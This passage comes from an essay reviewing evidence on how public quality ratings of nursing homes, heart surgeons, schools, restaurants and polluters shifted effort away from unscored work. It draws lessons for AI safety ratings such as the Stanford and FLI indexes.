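| Three other measures, including depression | Yes | No significant change |
| Citations for other aspects of care | No | Almost no change |
| Citations for quality of life and administration | No | Up |
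| All citations | Both | Up 1.2 per inspection |

Unscored quality fell only in the areas furthest from what the scheme scored. Lu suggests that when nurses worked on the scored measures, they also improved related care, which offset the time taken away from that care. Quality of life and administration competed for the same nurses but gained little from the work that raised scores. In the multitask model, related care would be a complement to scored work, while quality of life and administration would be substitutes for it.

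Lu does not conclude that the homes became worse overall. If the scored measures mattered most to residents' health, moving effort towards them could have done more good than harm. The result also covers less than six months of the scheme and only six pilot states. Families could still find out about unscored quality by looking up the citations, though this took effort.

Rachel Werner, Tamara Konetzka and Gregory Kruse were more hopeful in *Impact of Public Reporting on Unreported Quality of Care* (2009). They studied unscored clinical care under the same national scheme and concluded that the benefits of public reporting might extend beyond the areas it measured. They also warned that it might widen the gap between good and bad homes, a pattern that an average would hide.

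The two findings may differ partly because the studies measured different things. Werner, Konetzka and Kruse examined clinical care, which is close to what the scheme scored. Lu found almost no change in unscored care, but a decline in quality of life and administration. Time may also explain part of the difference. A home that has to raise its scores within a few months will probably reassign the nurses it already has, but over several years it can hire more or improve its training.

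Even outcomes closely related to the scored measures don't always improve. *Impact of Public Reporting on Quality of Postacute Care* (Werner, Konetzka and colleagues, 2009) used data from 1999 to 2005 on patients who went to a nursing home to recover after a hospital stay. It compared homes in the scheme with small homes that were exempt from it. Two of the three scored measures improved. The scheme did not score how many patients returned to hospital within 30 days for potentially preventable reasons, and that share did not significantly improve and in some cases got worse.

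Small homes may differ from large ones in ways that affect these trends, so this comparison is probably weaker than Lu's. But its unscored outcome, whether patients return to the hospital, matters more than most of the scored ones. Patients and their families would care much more about avoiding another hospital stay than about a small improvement in a published score. If the scored measures had captured what keeps patients well, fewer patients should have returned to the hospital.

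### Heart surgeons and their patients

A provider can also improve its score by changing whom it treats. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but doctors usually know more about a patient's condition than any database records.

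Suppose, for example, that a hospital operates on 100 patients who look identical in the state's data. Surgeons can tell that 50 of them have a 2% risk of dying and the other 50 have a 10% risk, so they expect six deaths, a rate of 6%. If they turn away 20 of the high-risk patients, the expected deaths among the remaining 80 fall to four, a rate of 5%. But if the 20 they refused have a 15% risk of dying without surgery, three of those patients can be expected to die too. The hospital's published death rate improves even though expected deaths among the original 100 patients rise from six to seven.

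*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found evidence of this sort of selection. It followed about 1.8 million older Americans who had heart attacks between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery. Hospitals have little choice over who arrives with a heart attack, and they could not remove a patient from the data by refusing to operate. The study compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in the other states, and counted patients as sicker if they had been in hospital during the previous year.

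| Within a year of the heart attack | Less ill patients | Sicker patients |
|---|---|---|
| Had bypass surgery | Up 0.8 to 1.4 points | Almost no change |
| Had angioplasty, a less invasive way to reopen arteries | No significant change | Down 1.5 to 1.7 points |
| Returned to hospital with heart failure | Down 0.2 points | Up about 2 points, from 9.4% |
| Died | No significant change | Up 0.8 points in one analysis, with no significant rise in the other |

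(The ranges reflect two assumptions about when New York's scores began to affect doctors.)

Hospital spending rose for both groups, and the sicker patients ended up worse off. Yet among bypass surgery patients alone, the group earlier studies had examined, the death rate appeared to fall by about one percentage point. Anyone who judged the policy by this scored figure would have called it a success.

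In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier patients for bypass surgery because of the scores. But the scores also led a larger share of the sickest patients to go to teaching hospitals, which the researchers counted as a benefit because they used teaching status as a rough marker of high quality. The study covers at most the first four years of the scores, and the researchers say long-run benefits could be large if hospitals improve their care or weaker surgeons stop operating.

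California and Wisconsin published death rates by illness instead of by operation, so hospitals got no credit for refusing to operate. Dranove and colleagues found no robust evidence that these scores changed who had surgery, and readmissions for heart failure fell by 0.6 points. The scores relied on less detailed data, so they may have had less influence on doctors.

Cheng (2025), in *Barriers to Choosing High-Quality Healthcare Providers*, found that Californian nursing homes also responded strategically to the government's star ratings, both in how they invested in quality and in which residents they admitted. Lu had found no sign of selective admission in 2002, when the scheme was new.

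AI developers have some control over which models outsiders see. Stanford's index is based on flagship models, so a company could document its flagship thoroughly while saying little about a riskier model that only its staff use. Raters could reduce this problem by asking about every model above a certain capability, including internal ones, much as California counted every heart attack patient. They would still rely on the company to tell them which models exist.

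### Tested and untested subjects

Schools give the clearest example of a spillover. Florida gives its public schools letter grades, and a school that earned two Fs within four years could lose pupils to private schools through vouchers. At the time, the state also tested science, but the results did not count towards the grade. In *The Impact of High-Stakes Testing on Student Proficiency in Low-Stakes Subjects* (2010), Marcus Winters, Julie Trivitt and Jay Greene compared schools just below and just above the cutoff between an F and a D. Such schools should be alike in most other respects, so differences in their later results probably come from the F.

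Pupils at the F schools made gains in science as well as in the scored subjects. Better reading may explain some of this, since it helps pupils understand science textbooks and test questions. A failing grade may also have pushed schools to fix problems that affected every subject, such as poor management.

However, Winters, Trivitt and Greene measured the effect of getting an F instead of a D, so all the schools they compared were already being graded. If grading had led every school in Florida to cut back on science, their comparison would not have shown it.

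From 1996, Chicago's school district held back pupils with low scores in reading and mathematics, and put schools on probation if too few of their pupils read at the expected level. In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005), Brian Jacob reports that scores in both subjects rose sharply compared with earlier trends and with other large cities. But teachers shifted away from science and social studies. Pupils also did not make comparable gains on a separate state exam that carried no penalties, so some of the improvement was specific to the test the district used to impose them.

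The same unscored subject gained in one system and lost attention in the other, so raters can't predict crowding out from the subject alone. Crowding out also depends on how a school raises its scores. Teaching children to read helps them in science, while drilling them on the format of a reading test takes time and helps with little else. An AI company faces a similar choice. It can study how its model could be misused, which might help it defend against several kinds of attack, or it can train the model on questions that resemble a public benchmark.

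### Whether the scored work improves

Crowding out is a trade-off worth discussing only if ratings improve the scored work. The best-known evidence that they do comes from restaurants in Los Angeles County, which have had to display hygiene grades in their windows since 1998. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. The fall in admissions made the study famous because restaurants can't easily fake it by tidying up for an inspector.

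Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader challenged that result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). With more data, they found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before Los Angeles introduced its grades, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. They also applied the original method to other southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, and found the same apparent benefit.

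The challenge is convincing on illness, because a Los Angeles policy could hardly have caused the same fall in counties without it. Inspection scores may still have risen because restaurants responded to the grades with cleaner kitchens, although inspectors may also have become more generous once a single lost point could drop a restaurant below an A. A higher AI rating also needs checking against an outcome that the rater doesn't control, but nobody yet has a reliable equivalent of hospital admissions for AI safety.

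Companies with poor environmental ratings seem to have cut their pollution. *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), by Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel, examines what happened when KLD, which rated companies for ethical investors, extended its ratings to hundreds of new companies. Those that received poor ratings then reduced their toxic emissions more than companies that received better ratings or none. The response was strongest where improvement was cheap or where companies expected to gain more from it, as in heavily regulated industries.

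Companies with high emissions have more room to cut them, so some of that difference might have appeared without a rating. Even so, the finding suggests that AI safety ratings will have the most effect on companies that can improve easily and that regulators are watching. Meta's improved safety framework fits this pattern. Mistral will be a useful test, because FLI has graded it only once.

Law schools changed how they operated in response to the annual rankings in *U.S. News & World Report*. For *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed administrators and teachers about the rankings. Schools moved scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores, spent more on promoting themselves to the academics who voted on their reputations, and placed some weaker applicants in part-time programmes whose scores the magazine didn't count. The interviews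 revealed changes that no published score would show, but they can't establish how much better or worse legal education became.

Improvements can also be temporary. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, a recent working paper on nursing homes, reports that homes improved sharply on several core aspects of care in response to inspections, but nearly all of these improvements ended as soon as the inspection did. The resulting ratings still predicted which homes were better, so a rating can rank companies correctly while making all of them look better than they usually are. FLI tells companies when it will collect evidence. A published policy usually stays published after that date, but a company could easily move staff from safety work back to other work.

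In a Cochrane review of 12 studies of published health care data, David Metcalfe and colleagues (2018) judged the evidence inadequate to guide policy directly. *Hospital quality reporting and improvement in quality of care for patients with acute myocardial infarction* also says there is insufficient evidence that publishing such data improves patients' health. It cites a randomised trial in which releasing hospitals' results did not significantly improve the care of heart patients.

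Newer data doesn't settle the question. *Public Reporting of Quality and Clinical Outcomes*, a study of American stroke care, found that hospitals that published their results gave patients every recommended treatment 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.3% at other hospitals. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients and hospitals. But hospitals that already gave good care may have been more willing to publish.

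### Conditions for crowding out

The evidence from these industries and the multitask model suggest four conditions that make crowding out more likely.

| Condition | Evidence elsewhere | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Scored and unscored work need the same people | Nurses in homes, teachers in Chicago | Holds for some work |
| A better score brings a large reward | Demand for nursing homes, sanctions on schools | Unproven |
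| The criteria stay the same long enough to plan around | Mostly inferred from theory | Holds better for FLI than for Stanford |
| The public cannot see the unscored outcome | Quality of life in homes, patients refused surgery | Holds |

The best evidence that competing tasks can cause crowding out comes from *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, an experiment by Hong, Hossain and colleagues with 126 workers in Chinese factories. Some of the workers received a bonus for each item they made. The bonus raised output at the expense of quality, which earned no bonus. Speed and care competed directly for each worker's hours.

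Only some kinds of safety work at an AI company compete for the same resources. Tests for dangerous capabilities and unpublished safety research both need skilled researchers and a great deal of computing power, so more of one could easily mean less of the other. Writing a whistleblowing policy mostly takes lawyers' time, which would not otherwise be spent protecting model weights from theft. The technical indicators are therefore the most likely to crowd out unscored work. Most of the disclosure indicators are more likely to waste some staff time than to weaken a company's security.

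Ratings in health care and education had much larger consequences than minor bad publicity. After Medicare began awarding stars in December 2008, one-star nursing homes typically lost 8% of their market share, while five-star homes gained more than 6%. But a commercial reward does not guarantee better service. Lu (2023) reported in *Residents at Risk*, written testimony to a US Senate committee, that nursing homes with higher ratings on the review site Yelp earned more, but found limited evidence that those ratings led homes to improve.

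Nobody has shown that customers leave an AI company because of a low safety grade, although some business customers ask about transparency. The reward for a good grade could grow quickly if governments or large customers began to require a minimum grade. Such a requirement would make ratings effective, but it would also make scored safety work more likely to crowd out unscored work.

Managers must also believe a score is valid before they will act on it. *Health Care Providers and the Public Reporting of Nursing Home Quality* describes a 2004 survey of 724 nursing home administrators, 80% of whom had looked at their home's first report card. Their response depended on whether they thought the scores were valid. Mistral rejects FLI's framework, so it may keep disputing the index instead of changing its practices.

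Changing the criteria weakens companies' incentive to concentrate on a few items. Stanford rewrote most of its index in 2025, so a company that had focused on the old list would have gained little in the new edition. FLI changes its indicators much less. Stable criteria make it easier to track a company over time, but they give companies more time to learn what earns a mark. A rater could keep a core of fixed indicators and rotate the others without announcing them in advance.

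AI companies most clearly meet the condition that quality is hard to see. *Ownership and Quality in Markets with Asymmetric Information* (Ben-Ner, Karaca-Mandic and Ren, 2012) found that for-profit nursing homes in Minnesota provided lower quality on several measures, especially those that residents and families could not easily observe. AI companies' customers likewise cannot punish neglect they cannot see, such as poor protection of model weights.

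A public-spirited mission may not protect unscored quality. In Lu's study of the 2002 nursing home scheme, nonprofit homes had fewer citations overall but shifted effort towards scored quality just as for-profit homes did. Nonprofits that relied more on donations were more likely to do worse on unscored quality, perhaps because donors also judged them by the published scores. AI companies that say they put safety first may therefore respond to ratings much like their competitors.

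Nursing homes can report falsely instead of moving staff. *Under pressure* (2019), a study of ratings and inaccurate self-reporting by nursing homes, describes false reporting as a "strong possibility". Lu could detect the decline in unscored quality because state inspectors visited the homes and recorded what they found. FLI has no inspectors to visit AI companies.
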